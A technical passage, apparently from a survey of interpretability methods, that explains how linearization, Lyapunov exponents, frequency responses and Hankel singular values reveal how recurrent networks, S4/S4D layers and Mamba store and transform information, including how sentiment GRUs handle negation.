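The output is u − v. When m is 0, u is on the steep part of its curve and v is on the flat part, so the slope of the output with respect to x is 0.93. When m is −2, the positions are reversed and the slope is −0.93. If "bad" is an input of −0.5, it lowers the output by 0.40 on its own and raises it by 0.44 after "not". If the trace halves with every word, the slope goes from −0.93 to 0 to 0.61 and then back towards 0.93, so the negation wears off.

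Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first looked for such a mechanism in a toy language with known rules. Ordinary words had values of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU on random 50-word reviews to output the running total after each word.

Like the networks trained on real reviews, this network stored the total along a line of slow points. Ordinary words moved the state along the line. The two modifiers pushed it off the line, where it stayed for one word after "extremely" and four after "not". With J_x recalculated at the displaced state, the linear formula gave about 92% of the next word's true effect on the output.

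The state also returned to the line with nearly linear dynamics. Among the eigenmodes at nearby fixed points, a very fast one responded most strongly to "extremely" and an oscillating pair responded most strongly to "not". An oscillation suits negation because the effect must last four words and then stop, and a single exponential decay cannot produce that pattern. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo deleted the fast mode's component from the state, "extremely" no longer affected "bad". Deleting the oscillating pair's component stopped "not" from affecting later words, even when neutral words separated them.

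### Modifier words in real reviews

With real reviews, nobody supplies a list of modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them in a GRU trained on Yelp by starting from a point on the line, feeding in one word, and calculating the change in the input Jacobian:

ΔJ_x = J_x(state after the word) − J_x(h*)

They did this for the 10,000 most common words and measured the size of each change by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most words changed the Jacobian very little, but a few changed it a lot. They picked out the words above a cutoff of 0.1, which they call arbitrary but not critical. These included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious words such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

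The next test measured the network's impulse response. The network received "not" or "extremely", followed by blank filler tokens. Each modifier pushed the state off the line, and the state returned over 5 to 10 steps. These movements lie outside the two directions with the most variance, so the usual plot of a network's activity doesn't show them.

The quantity w·ΔJ_x x, where w holds the output weights, measures how much a modifier changes a later word's immediate effect on the prediction. Across 100 positive and 100 negative words, this change was close to zero after "the". After "extremely", positive words counted as more positive and negative words as more negative. "Not" shifted positive words downward and negative words strongly upward.

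The states that followed the modifiers lay almost in a plane, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other. Two components accounted for 96.2% of the states' variance. The modifiers' effects decayed with mean time constants of 2.6 tokens along the first component and 4.3 along the second. After ten tokens, only 2% of the first component and 10% of the second remain, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's description of modifiers as acting for "tens of tokens" seems to overstate the duration.

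The two components mostly serve the same function at different speeds, though the effects of some words depend on only one of them. The effect of "stars" on the prediction depends strongly on the first component and hardly at all on the second. The words "zero" and "five" move the state only along the first. The network can therefore adjust how it processes "zero stars" without the adjustment lasting far into the sentence.

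### Adding a product to the linear model

The natural repair is to let the input Jacobian vary with the state:

J_x(h) ≈ J_x(h*) + (m_1·(h − h*)) A_1 + … + (m_P·(h − h*)) A_P

Each m_p is a direction in the state, and the dot product measures how far a modifier has pushed the state in that direction. The matrix A_p gives the resulting change in how the network reads words. The correction is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the state for a fixed word and in the word for a fixed state. One such term captured 83% of the variation in the Jacobian across the modifier words, two captured 96%, and three 98%.

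Suppose "not" comes k words before "bad" and decays as the linear model predicts. The correction then adds the following to the effect of "bad" on the output:

(m_1·J_h^(k−1) J_x x_not)(w·A_1 x_bad) + …

When one word changes how a recurrent network reads the next, the network's response includes a product of the two words' inputs. A Volterra series, which extends the impulse response to nonlinear systems, represents such products of inputs at different delays in its second-order terms.

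Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also found that the GRU gave extra weight to words at both ends of a review. The GRU's trained starting state lies off the line and acts like "extremely" on the first few words. The last words count more because a word's effect on the output starts high and takes about 50 tokens to fall to its lasting value, mainly through two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. This is an ordinary linear impulse response and requires no change in J_x. Both effects are small. Removing the starting state's component in the modifier plane reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68, or 0.17 percentage points, and adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review reduced it by 20.

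These findings were then built into a bag-of-words classifier. Each of 400 modifier words changed the weights of the words that followed it. This effect decayed exponentially, with a separate strength and time constant for each modifier.

| Model | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With modifiers that scale the ordinary word weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
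| With modifiers that use separate word weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With separate weights and the effects at both ends | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the full version closes about 90% of the gap between bag of words and the GRU. On IMDB, the GRU hardly beats bag of words, so there is little gap to explain.

### Removing the modifier directions

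The close match in accuracy does not prove that the GRU works this way. The full version of the classifier has five extra weights for every word in a vocabulary of about 90,000, and those weights might have captured other regularities. The 98% figure does not prove it either, because it describes how the Jacobian varies, not whether that variation affects any classifications.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore intervened on the GRU itself, deleting the state's component in a three-dimensional modifier subspace after every word. The network then gave nearly the same predictions for "awesome", "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" reviews, while its prediction for the plain "awesome" review hardly changed. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by as much as it did when they shuffled the words. Deleting three random directions had a negligible effect.

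This is stronger evidence because it changes only one part of the network. If the GRU had handled negation elsewhere, it would still have read "not awesome" correctly. The random control is fairly weak, however. The network has at least 194 modes, so three random directions contain on average less than 2% of the state's variance. A stronger control would delete directions with as much activity as the modifier subspace. The network still read the plain review correctly, which partly makes up for this weakness, since general damage would probably have affected that reading too.

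The LSTM gave very similar results, and the update gate RNN also processed modifiers. The vanilla network had no clear modifier subspace, and shuffling did not hurt its accuracy. Vanilla networks could in theory use the same mechanism, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that they are hard to train to do so.

### Why linearized trajectories drift

Recalculating J_x handles one word at a time. Running a linear model through a whole review is harder, because each step starts from the previous step's mistake. To first order, the error obeys

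error_t = J_h error_(t−1) + new error_t

If each step adds an error of 0.01 in a direction with eigenvalue 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.1. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, it reaches 1.6 after 175 steps. The model's errors therefore build up most in the directions that store information longest. The resulting error in the state may lead the analyst to choose the wrong fixed point, and therefore the wrong Jacobians, for the next step.

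The Jacobian switching linear dynamical system of Smith and colleagues tries to prevent this during training. A switching linear system uses different linear equations in different regions of the state space. Here, a second network E looks at the current linear state a_(t−1) and chooses an expansion point e_t. The linear state then follows

a_t = e_t + J_h(e_t)(a_(t−1) − e_t) + J_x(e_t)(x_t − x*)

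Both Jacobians come from the recurrent network, so the linear version has no separate matrices to learn. The training loss has four terms. Two measure how well the recurrent network and its linear version each perform the task, one penalizes expansion points that are not fixed points, and one penalizes differences between the two versions' states.

Smith and colleagues compared this with the standard method on two tasks with 25-step trials, training ten networks for each method. They measured the error as a fraction of the true state's size:

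| Task | Network | Standard linearization, one step ahead | Switching version, whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | 100-unit GRU | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| Adding up the signal selected by a cue | 128-unit vanilla | 0.385 | 0.009 |

The standard method had much larger errors than the switching version, even though it had one advantage in the comparison. It received the true previous state at every step, while the switching version ran on its own output.

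The memory task contains a simple counterpart of "not bad". A pulse of −1 should flip a stored +1 but leave a stored −1 unchanged, so the network has to respond to the same input differently depending on its state. Smith and colleagues found that, at each of the eight expansion points, pulses that would flip a bit projected strongly onto the leading left eigenvectors, while pulses that repeated the stored bit hardly did.

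The method was also built into a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The switching version had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so one linear system was enough.

The errors are low partly because joint training changes the network. In the memory task, it replaced the usual stable points and saddles with eight fixed points that neither attracted nor repelled strongly, even when training started from an ordinary trained GRU. In the cued task, the fixed points stayed much the same.

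It is also unclear how well the method would work on language. It evaluates J_x at points that training pushes to become fixed points, but the Yelp GRU responds differently to "bad" when its state is away from its line of fixed points. Smith and colleagues expect their approximation to fail for networks that are poorly described as switching between fixed points, and suggest using such failures to find the limits of fixed-point analysis.

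Other switching models make different compromises. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) criticizes models with a limited set of linear regimes because jumps between regimes often create artifacts. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) uses recurrent networks that are exactly linear within each region, so their Jacobians and fixed points have simple formulas. This avoids the linear approximation, but only for networks built this way.

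### Following the network's own trajectory

Another option is to linearize at every state the network visits instead of at fixed points. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, analyse a method that does this repeatedly. It starts with a guess for all the states in a sequence, linearizes at each guess, solves the resulting LTV system, and uses the solution as the next guess. They prove the guesses converge to the true trajectory under an assumption about how the Jacobian products grow or shrink. Convergence is fast if small disturbances die out. If they grow, the method may need too many rounds to be useful. So a linear description can follow a whole sequence without drifting, but it needs a new Jacobian for each word and applies only to that sequence.

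Let J_t be the recurrent Jacobian at the state and word of step t. After T words, a small disturbance to the starting state has been multiplied by

P_T = J_T J_(T−1) … J_1

The eigenvalues of the separate factors can be badly misleading about this product. Suppose one matrix has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and another has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). All their eigenvalues are zero, and applying either matrix twice reduces any disturbance to zero. But alternating the two matrices doubles a disturbance at every step if it starts in the right direction.

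Lyapunov exponents describe the growth of the whole product. If σ_i is the i-th singular value of P_T, which measures its stretching along one of a set of perpendicular directions, the exponent is

μ_i = the limit of (1/T) ln σ_i as T grows

When every step has the same Jacobian, the exponents are the logarithms of its eigenvalues' magnitudes. The 0.9 system has an exponent μ of −0.105, and −1/μ equals its time constant of 9.5 steps. If a single unit's Jacobian is 0.9 for half the words and 0.084 for the other half, the exponent is the average of the two logarithms, −1.29, and the time constant is 0.8 words. Words that nearly erase the state lower this average sharply.

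Calculating P_T directly fails for long sequences because its entries become huge or tiny and its columns all turn towards the fastest-growing direction. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) uses the standard remedy, which is to multiply a set of perpendicular unit vectors by each Jacobian in turn and regularly make them perpendicular and of unit length again. Each exponent is the logarithm of the stretching removed from one vector, averaged over the steps. The paper discards the first part of the run, before the state reaches its usual range.

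For a network that reads text, the exponents depend on the text as well as on the weights. In *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) trained a 228-unit LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and then switched off its input. Two states that started within about one ten-millionth of each other in every component eventually followed completely different paths, which indicates chaos and a positive largest exponent. When the same network read real words, two states that started far apart came together after about 70 steps.

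This evidence covers only one unit's activity in one pair of trajectories for each condition. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) found no chaos in trained vanilla and LSTM language models, with or without input, in about 15,000 runs per setting, so chaos at zero input is not a general feature of trained language networks. But where it occurs, a linearization at zero input describes behaviour that the network may never show while reading. In a related result, Engelken and colleagues found that a fluctuating input could greatly reduce chaos in random networks.

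In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) looked for a link between Lyapunov exponents and performance. They trained 512-unit LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, using 60 combinations of training settings. The networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero predicted better. This may be because slower decay lets information and training signals travel further, but Vogt and colleagues say this explanation still needs testing. They estimated the exponents from ten sequences of only 100 characters and left out the LSTM's gating variables, which can have their own dynamics.

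A Lyapunov exponent describes an infinitely long run, so, like an eigenvalue, it can miss temporary growth in a short text, such as a review of perhaps 175 words. For short texts, researchers can calculate (1/T) ln σ_i over the actual sequence. *KPFlow* (2025) calls this the finite-time version of the exponent.

Neither version identifies what the network retains. To find that, one can apply the product of the later Jacobians to J_x x for a particular word, which gives the word's impulse response in that text. In "not bad", J_x for "bad" is computed at the state after "not", so the response to "bad" includes the effect of the negation, which the fixed-point model leaves out.

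## What does the frequency response of a linear state-space model show?

S4, the Structured State Space Sequence model, is a widely used state-space design with fixed coefficients, and S4D is a simpler version in which the matrix A is diagonal. The core of each S4 or S4D layer is a set of LTI systems, one for each channel (each number in a token's vector). A Bode plot of these systems, calculated from the trained weights, is therefore exact for inputs of any size. A recurrent network, by contrast, has a frequency response only after linearization, and then only for small disturbances near a chosen state.

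### One mode and its memory

Both designs start from equations in continuous time, where h′ is the state's rate of change:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t) + D x(t)

Suppose the input is e^(ist), a wave of frequency s. Once the effect of the starting state has died out, the state is v e^(ist) for some fixed vector v. Substituting this into the first equation gives is v = A v + B, so v = (isI − A)^(−1) B. The output is then the input multiplied by

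G(is) = C (isI − A)^(−1) B + D

When A is diagonal with entries a_1 to a_n, inverting the matrix only means dividing by each is − a_j:

G(is) = c_1/(is − a_1) + … + c_n/(is − a_n) + D

Each c_j is the product of the jth entries of B and C, and the a_j are the poles. If a pole is −d + iω, its term has a gain of |c|/√(d² + (s − ω)²) at frequency s. This gain peaks at s = ω and is smaller by a factor of √2 at s = ω ± d.

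A mode with a = −0.5 + 10i and c = 1 has a gain of 2 at frequency 10, 1.41 at frequencies 9.5 and 10.5, and only 0.1 at zero. The layer treats tokens as samples taken a step Δ apart, so each token multiplies the mode by λ = e^(aΔ). With Δ = 0.01, λ has a magnitude of e^(−0.005) and an angle of 0.1 radians. The time constant is 1/0.005, or 200 tokens, and the period is 2π/0.1, or about 63 tokens. A brief input therefore leaves an oscillation that completes about three cycles before it decays to 37% of its initial size.

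The width of the peak gives the same time constant. Half the width is 0.005 radians per token, and its reciprocal is 200 tokens. A sharp peak means a long memory for patterns that repeat at the peak's frequency.

Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, point out that Δ changes decay and frequency together. With Δ = 0.001, the same mode has a time constant of 2,000 tokens and a period of 628 tokens. With Δ = 0.1, the time constant is 20 tokens and the period is 6.3. They also say that |ωΔ| must be below π, because otherwise the mode can have the same frequency per token as another, which wastes one of the layer's states.

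Because the plot is exact, it can predict behaviour that ordinary testing misses. S4's matrix A is a diagonal matrix plus a simple correction, which S4D drops. On sCIFAR, where a model classifies small photographs fed in one pixel at a time, *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (2022) reports 91.8% accuracy for S4 and 89.9% for the version of S4D that drops only this correction. *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization* (Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2023) plots the gain of the two systems before training. S4's curve is smooth, but S4D's has spikes. As states are added, the curves converge at low frequencies, while the last spike moves to higher frequencies without shrinking. The two systems should therefore respond almost identically to smooth inputs but very differently to a wave at the frequency of a spike.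 Adding such waves to the input confirmed that S4D was very sensitive to them, both in a synthetic example and on sCIFAR.

### Why the response favours low frequencies

In *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models*, Yu and colleagues gave an S4D model inputs made of three waves, cos t, cos 16t and cos 256t, with varying amplitudes. The model had to estimate each amplitude, and it did much better on the slowest wave than on the fastest.

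They define this frequency bias by how much the response varies, since gain alone would be misleading. The skip path D passes every frequency equally, so a system can have a high gain at high frequencies and still be unable to tell one of them from another. The total variation between frequencies a and b is the largest value that the sum

|G(is_1) − G(is_0)| + … + |G(is_N) − G(is_(N−1))|

can take for any choice of frequencies a = s_0 < s_1 < … < s_N = b. A flat stretch has no variation, however high it is. A system is biased toward low frequencies if it has more variation in an interval near zero than in an equally long interval far from zero. The variation matters in practice: removing D from an S4D model cost less than 2% of accuracy on sCIFAR, but the model failed completely without A, B and C.

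The bias begins with the initialization. Most of these models use HiPPO (high-order polynomial projection operators), which was designed to make the state store the coefficients of polynomials that approximate the input so far. In the common diagonal version with n states, every pole has a real part of −0.5, and the imaginary parts are 0, ±π, ±2π and so on up to about nπ/2. All the modes of one system therefore start with the same time constant, 2/Δ tokens, where Δ is the step size. With 64 states, the highest pole frequency is about 100 radians per unit time. If Δ is 0.01, this is a period of about six tokens, and no mode is tuned to a shorter period.

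Yu and colleagues prove that above a frequency S higher than every pole, the real part of the response varies by at most

|c_1|/|S − ω_1| + … + |c_n|/|S − ω_n|

For the mode at frequency 10, the variation above frequency 100 is at most 1/90, whatever the decay rates are.

Training could in principle move the poles to higher frequencies, but an error far from a pole's frequency has almost no effect on the gradient, which determines how training changes the pole. Shifting a pole changes its response at frequency s at a rate of |c|/((s − ω)² + d²). For the example mode, this rate is 4 at frequency 10, 0.8 at frequency 11 and 0.00012 at frequency 100.

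Yu and colleagues checked this by training an S4D model on sCIFAR for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The imaginary parts of the poles, which set the modes' frequencies, shifted by only 1.43% on average. The products of B and C, which set how strongly each mode counts, changed by 118%, and D changed by 89%. The real parts changed about 1,000-fold on average, although a few extreme modes may dominate that figure. A stable mode has a negative real part, so a change this large can only be towards faster decay.

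A small example shows how a pole can get stuck. Yu and colleagues trained a single mode to match a target response with a strong peak at frequency −50, another at +50 that was 25 times weaker, and tiny ripples near zero. When the pole started above 24.5, it moved to the weak peak because that was closer. When it started among the ripples or moved into them, it stayed there, even though the ripples were only 0.2% as high as the strong peak.

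### Changing the bias

The first remedy multiplies the imaginary parts of the initial poles by a factor α, which widens or narrows the range of frequencies the modes cover. Sampling limits how far the modes can usefully spread, because different frequencies can produce identical samples. For example, cos 5t and cos t have the same values at every multiple of π.

The second remedy multiplies the transfer function by (1 + |s|)^β. A positive β strengthens the response at high frequencies and the gradient from errors there. With β = 2, the single mode in the small example reached one of the two peaks wherever it started.

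Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on photographs of faces that an S4D model received row by row and had to reproduce, with D removed to prevent simple copying. They then added stripes to the images. Horizontal stripes change slowly along the sequence, so they are low-frequency noise, and vertical stripes are high-frequency noise. The table gives the fraction of low-frequency noise that survived in the output divided by the fraction of high-frequency noise that survived:

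| | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 44,630,000 | 119,800 | 174 |
| α = 1 | 491,200 | 17,580 | 57 |
| α = 10 | 96,540 | 607 | 6.4 |
| α = 100 | 3.2 | 0.0038 | 0.000006 |

The standard model, with α = 1 and β = 0, passes low-frequency noise about 17,600 times as well as high-frequency noise. When α is large, the model passes high-frequency noise better.

With both remedies, S4D averaged 88.26% on the Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with sequences of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, compared with 84.89% for the original S4D. But more high-frequency response is not always better. In separate tests of the two settings on sCIFAR, the model did best with a wider range of frequencies (α = 4) but less weight on the high ones (β = −0.5).

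Later work has tried to fit the frequency response to the data. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*, show that, for long sequences and uncorrelated inputs, the squared gain |H|² determines which frequency components a simple learner learns from few examples. Their method measures the power of the training inputs at each frequency, finds the frequencies where this power differs most between classes relative to its spread within each class, and places the initial poles at those frequencies. In deep S4D models, they apply this initialization only to the first layer.

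The gains depend on the amount of training data. Across eight benchmarks, the method raised the deep models' final accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points with 1% of the training data, but lowered it by 0.4 points with the full training set. Longer training also removes most of the benefit. On handwritten digits presented pixel by pixel, with about 2% of the data, models reached 80% accuracy after an average of 20 epochs with the method and 34 without it. After 100 epochs, accuracy differed by only 0.12 points. So a poor initial response slows learning, but other parts of the network can often compensate for it even if the poles hardly move.

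Solozabal and colleagues instead spread the poles evenly over all frequencies, whatever the value of Δ. This let them train a model from scratch on PathX-256, a task with very long sequences in which the model judges whether a path connects two points in an image. Earlier models had needed extensive pretraining.

The impulse responses of ordinary S4D filters trained on sCIFAR had peaks at delays that correspond to nearby pixels in the image. Each row is 32 pixels long, so the pixel directly above the current one arrived 32 tokens earlier. A filter with a long memory in tokens may therefore use only nearby pixels, and a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that the model uses distant information.

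### How many states does a learned filter need?

The number of modes can greatly overstate how much a system remembers. A better measure comes from asking how past inputs affect future outputs. Suppose the input stops after step 0. The output at step i is then

y_i = g_i x_0 + g_(i+1) x_(−1) + g_(i+2) x_(−2) + …

The coefficients form a Hankel matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is g_(i+j). Past inputs affect future outputs only through the state at step 0, so the rank of this matrix is the smallest number of states that can reproduce the impulse response exactly. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, 2023) attributes this result to Ho and Kalman. The matrix's singular values, called the Hankel singular values, measure how strongly each of a set of perpendicular input patterns affects the future output.

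For example, the impulse response 0.9^k + 0.89^k has two modes, with time constants of 9.5 and 8.6 steps. Its Hankel singular values are 10.07 and 0.0064. An exact match needs two states, but one state gives a close approximation because the two modes store nearly the same information.

For a system with known matrices, the calculation uses two others, called Gramians:

P = B Bᵀ + A B Bᵀ Aᵀ + A² B Bᵀ (A²)ᵀ + …

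Q = Cᵀ C + Aᵀ Cᵀ C A + (A²)ᵀ Cᵀ C A² + …

P is large in directions of the state that inputs easily reach, and Q is large in directions that strongly affect later outputs. The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. A slow mode therefore adds little to them unless inputs reach it and the output depends on it.

Balanced truncation uses these values to shrink a system. It changes coordinates so that P and Q become the same diagonal matrix, then deletes the states with the smallest entries. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer, 2025) gives the standard guarantee that the output error is at most twice the sum of the deleted values times the size of the input. In the two-mode example, the error from keeping one state is at most 1.3% of the input's size.

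Massaroli and colleagues applied this analysis to language models such as Hyena and H3, which use long convolution filters to mix information across positions. A filter without a small state-space form makes generation slow, because the model has to go back over all the earlier tokens for each new one. They fitted a small diagonal state-space model to each filter by minimizing the squared difference between the impulse responses, a process they call distillation. The Hankel singular values predicted that the fit would need about 16 states per filter for the group's own MultiHyena design, fewer than 32 for Hyena and fewer than 8 for H3.

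With too few states, some abilities disappeared abruptly:

| States per filter | LAMBADA | Winogrande | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MultiHyena | 43.2% | 52.7% | 64.6% | 34.1% |
| 16 | 43.1% | 52.6% | 64.7% | 34.1% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.8% | 51.5% | 32.7% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 49.6% | 53.7% | 26.4% |

To predict the last word of a LAMBADA passage, a model needs information from well before it. Winogrande offers two choices, so guessing scores about 50%. The original model scored barely above that, so its score could not fall far. The choice of benchmark therefore matters as much as the number of states. Parnichkun and colleagues distilled a related model to only 4 states per filter with almost no loss on four benchmarks, but LAMBADA was not among them.

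Ordinary S5 layers, which are diagonal systems that share one state among many channels, are much harder to shrink. Schwerdtner and colleagues found that their Hankel singular values decay slowly. The researchers then trained comparable models with a penalty on the sum of these values and deleted 80% of the states from both:

| Task | Trained normally | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| sCIFAR | 21.1% | 81.4% |
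| Handwritten digits | 11.1% | 98.9% |
| Film reviews | 51.3% | 87.0% |
| Path task, 1,024 pixels | 50.4% | 50.5% |

On the path task, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the penalty did not help and hardly changed the singular values. On the first three tasks, however, a network can do well with far fewer states than it uses after ordinary training. A trained model's Hankel singular values therefore describe the solution that training found, and they can overstate the memory the task requires.

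These results are consistent with the 16 states per filter in MultiHyena, because the S5 layers for sCIFAR have 384 states for 512 input channels, less than one per channel, whereas each distilled filter has 16 of its own. *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (2024) also uses balanced truncation, but retrains the smaller model afterwards.

### Learning the transfer function directly

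Parnichkun and colleagues leave out A, B and C during training and learn the coefficients of the transfer function itself:

H(z) = h_0 + (b_1 z^(−1) + … + b_n z^(−n)) / (1 + a_1 z^(−1) + … + a_n z^(−n))

Here a_1 to a_n are ordinary coefficients, and the poles are the roots of the denominator. A fast Fourier transform of each set of coefficients gives the numerator and denominator at evenly spaced frequencies. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives the frequency response, and an inverse transform gives the impulse response, after a correction for truncating it at the sequence length. The memory and time this takes don't grow with the number of states. On the Long Range Arena, training was on average 35% faster than with S4, and the average accuracy was 87.71%.

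This form can represent repeated poles, such as 1/(z − 0.9)², which a diagonal A cannot. However, stability is harder to guarantee. A diagonal model can keep each pole inside the unit circle directly, but here the poles are the roots of a long polynomial, which are hard to locate from its coefficients. Parnichkun and colleagues start all the coefficients at zero, which satisfies a simple condition that ensures stability by the widest margin. Someone studying the trained layer can compute the Bode plot directly from the coefficients, but has to find the roots to get the time constants.

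A test of a transfer-function model and S4 shows why some memories need many states. Each model had to repeat a random signal after a delay of 1,000 steps. A pure delay of this length has about 1,000 Hankel singular values, all equal, so a small group of states cannot approximate it well. With 512 states, the error was 0.38 for the transfer-function model and 0.22 for S4. With 1,024 states, the errors fell to 0.006 and 0.029, respectively.

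### What the plot leaves out

If two LTI layers follow each other directly, their transfer functions multiply. For example, if the first layer has a gain of 2 at frequency 10 and 0.1 at frequency 20, and the second has a gain of 0.1 at frequency 10 and 2 at frequency 20, their combined gain is 0.2 at both frequencies. But suppose the network squares the signal between the layers. A wave of amplitude 1 at frequency 10 leaves the first layer with amplitude 2, and squaring turns it into a constant plus a wave of amplitude 2 at frequency 20. The second layer then doubles that wave to amplitude 4. The network therefore responds strongly at frequency 20 to an input at frequency 10, even though the product of the two Bode plots suggests that little of that input would pass through.

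Real models usually have a smoother function such as GELU between their layers, but it also creates new frequencies. The plot for a deep layer is still exact for that layer's own input, though it doesn't give the response to the original tokens, because earlier nonlinear steps have turned those tokens into features.

The skip path D can make the plot of even a single system misleading. At frequencies far above the poles, the gain approaches |D|, however little the state contributes. D can also cancel a mode. The example mode has a response of exactly 2 at frequency 10, so setting D = −2 makes the total response zero there and close to −2 at distant frequencies. The system's sharpest resonance then appears as a dip in the gain curve. Plotting C(isI − A)^(−1)B separately from D avoids this confusion.

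### How far does an explicit formula for S4D go?

Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation*, try to carry the analysis through the nonlinearity. Their network has one S4D layer, then GELU, then an average over time and a linear readout. They expand GELU as a power series:

GELU(y) = a_0 + a_1 y + a_2 y² + a_3 y³ + …

Before GELU, each channel y is a weighted sum of the layer's modes. The first-order term therefore adds separate contributions from the modes, and the second-order term contains products of pairs of them. These products are the second-order terms of a Volterra series, because each mode is a weighted sum of past inputs. A recurrent network needed the same kind of correction for "not bad".

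The network sorted recordings of brain activity into two classes. The linear part of the expansion accounted for 83% of the network's classification performance, and adding the second-order terms raised this to 94%. Some interactions between modes were informative on their own. For example, the average product of modes 4 and 8 differed between the classes.

The full series is exact, but it only rewrites the network's equations. The useful finding is that two terms come close to the full series, but the test covered only one layer with 64 states and one dataset. Training changed the mixing and readout weights but left the poles at their initial values, so the test provides no evidence about learned timescales. Shikder and colleagues also excluded every recording the network misclassified. If 83% is the share of the remaining recordings that the linear part classified correctly, guessing would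 have scored about 50%.

The 94% figure comes from clipping the inputs to GELU to a fixed range and fitting a polynomial there, not from cutting off the exact series. The fit may be poor for larger inputs, which a different dataset or a trained set of poles could produce.

Depth is the harder problem. A quadratic approximation of one layer contains products of two past inputs. Adding a second quadratic layer produces products of four, and six layers, the number in many Long Range Arena models, produce products of up to 64. The formula would still be explicit, but it would have too many terms for anyone to read. The paper's full title mentions language modelling, but the paper includes no tests on language or on networks with more than one layer.

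## What is left of these tools when the model's dynamics depend on its input?

An S4 layer uses the same matrices at every token, so one Bode plot describes its linear part, including its bias toward low frequencies. A layer in a selective state-space model such as Mamba instead computes most of its coefficients from the current token. The update is still linear in the state, so much of the earlier algebra still applies, but the results describe the model on one particular text.

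### How the three versions of Mamba update their state

All three versions start from the same continuous-time equations as S4, with a step size Δ between tokens. The layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from its current input, using the function softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) to keep Δ_t positive. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update in the released code of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 as

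h_t = e^(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

In Mamba-1, A is diagonal with negative entries, so each number in the state decays at its own rate. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads that share coefficients. Each head has a single negative number a, so its whole state shrinks by one factor, α_t = e^(Δ_t a), and keeps its direction.

Mamba-3 also turns the state. It arranges the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle θ_t that the layer computes from the input. With R_t for these rotations, the update is

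h_t = α_t R_t h_(t−1) + β_t R_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t

The middle term adds the previous token's input a second time. A number w_t between 0 and 1, also computed from the input, splits the weight between the current and previous tokens, with γ_t = w_t Δ_t and β_t = (1 − w_t) Δ_t α_t. Setting w_t = 1 and all angles to zero reduces the model to Mamba-2.

### An impulse response for every pair of tokens

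Write Ā_k for the transition at token k, the matrix that multiplies the old state. Substituting the Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 update into itself from a zero start gives y_t as a sum over past inputs, in which x_s has the weight

g(t, s) = C_t · (Ā_t Ā_(t−1) … Ā_(s+1)) Δ_s B_s

In an LTI system this would be C A^(t−s) B, which depends only on the age t − s. Here Δ_s and B_s depend on the token that writes to the state, C_t depends on the token that reads from it, and the product depends on every token after s up to t. Two words ten tokens apart can interact strongly in one sentence and hardly at all in another. In Mamba-3, token s has a second route into the state through token s + 1, so its weight is

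g(t, s) = (γ_s α_(s+1) + β_(s+1)) α_(s+2) … α_t C_t · (R_t … R_(s+1)) B_s

for any t after s.

Suppose we hold all the coefficients at the values they take on one text. This gives a frozen linear map, which is an LTV system. A wave e^(iωt) sent through it comes out as

y_t = e^(iωt) [g(t, t) + g(t, t−1) e^(−iω) + g(t, t−2) e^(−2iω) + …]

The bracket is the gain and phase at frequency ω, but it changes with t, so the layer has a different frequency response at every position of every text. This variation also adds other frequencies to a pure wave, which never happens in an LTI system. The experiment can only be done on paper, because a wave sent through the real layer would change the coefficients.

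### One token can clear the state

A mode with a decay rate of 1 has an entry of −1 in A. Each token multiplies the mode's state by e^(−Δ_t), where Δ_t is the token's step size, so the fraction left after many tokens is e^(−S), where S is the sum of their step sizes. If a hundred tokens each have a step size of 0.01, the sum is 1 and 37% remains. If one of them has a step size of 3 instead, the sum is 3.99 and about 2% remains.

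The time constant in this passage is 100 tokens at an ordinary token and a third of a token at the exceptional one. The average decay rate over the passage corresponds to a time constant of 25 tokens, which matches neither.

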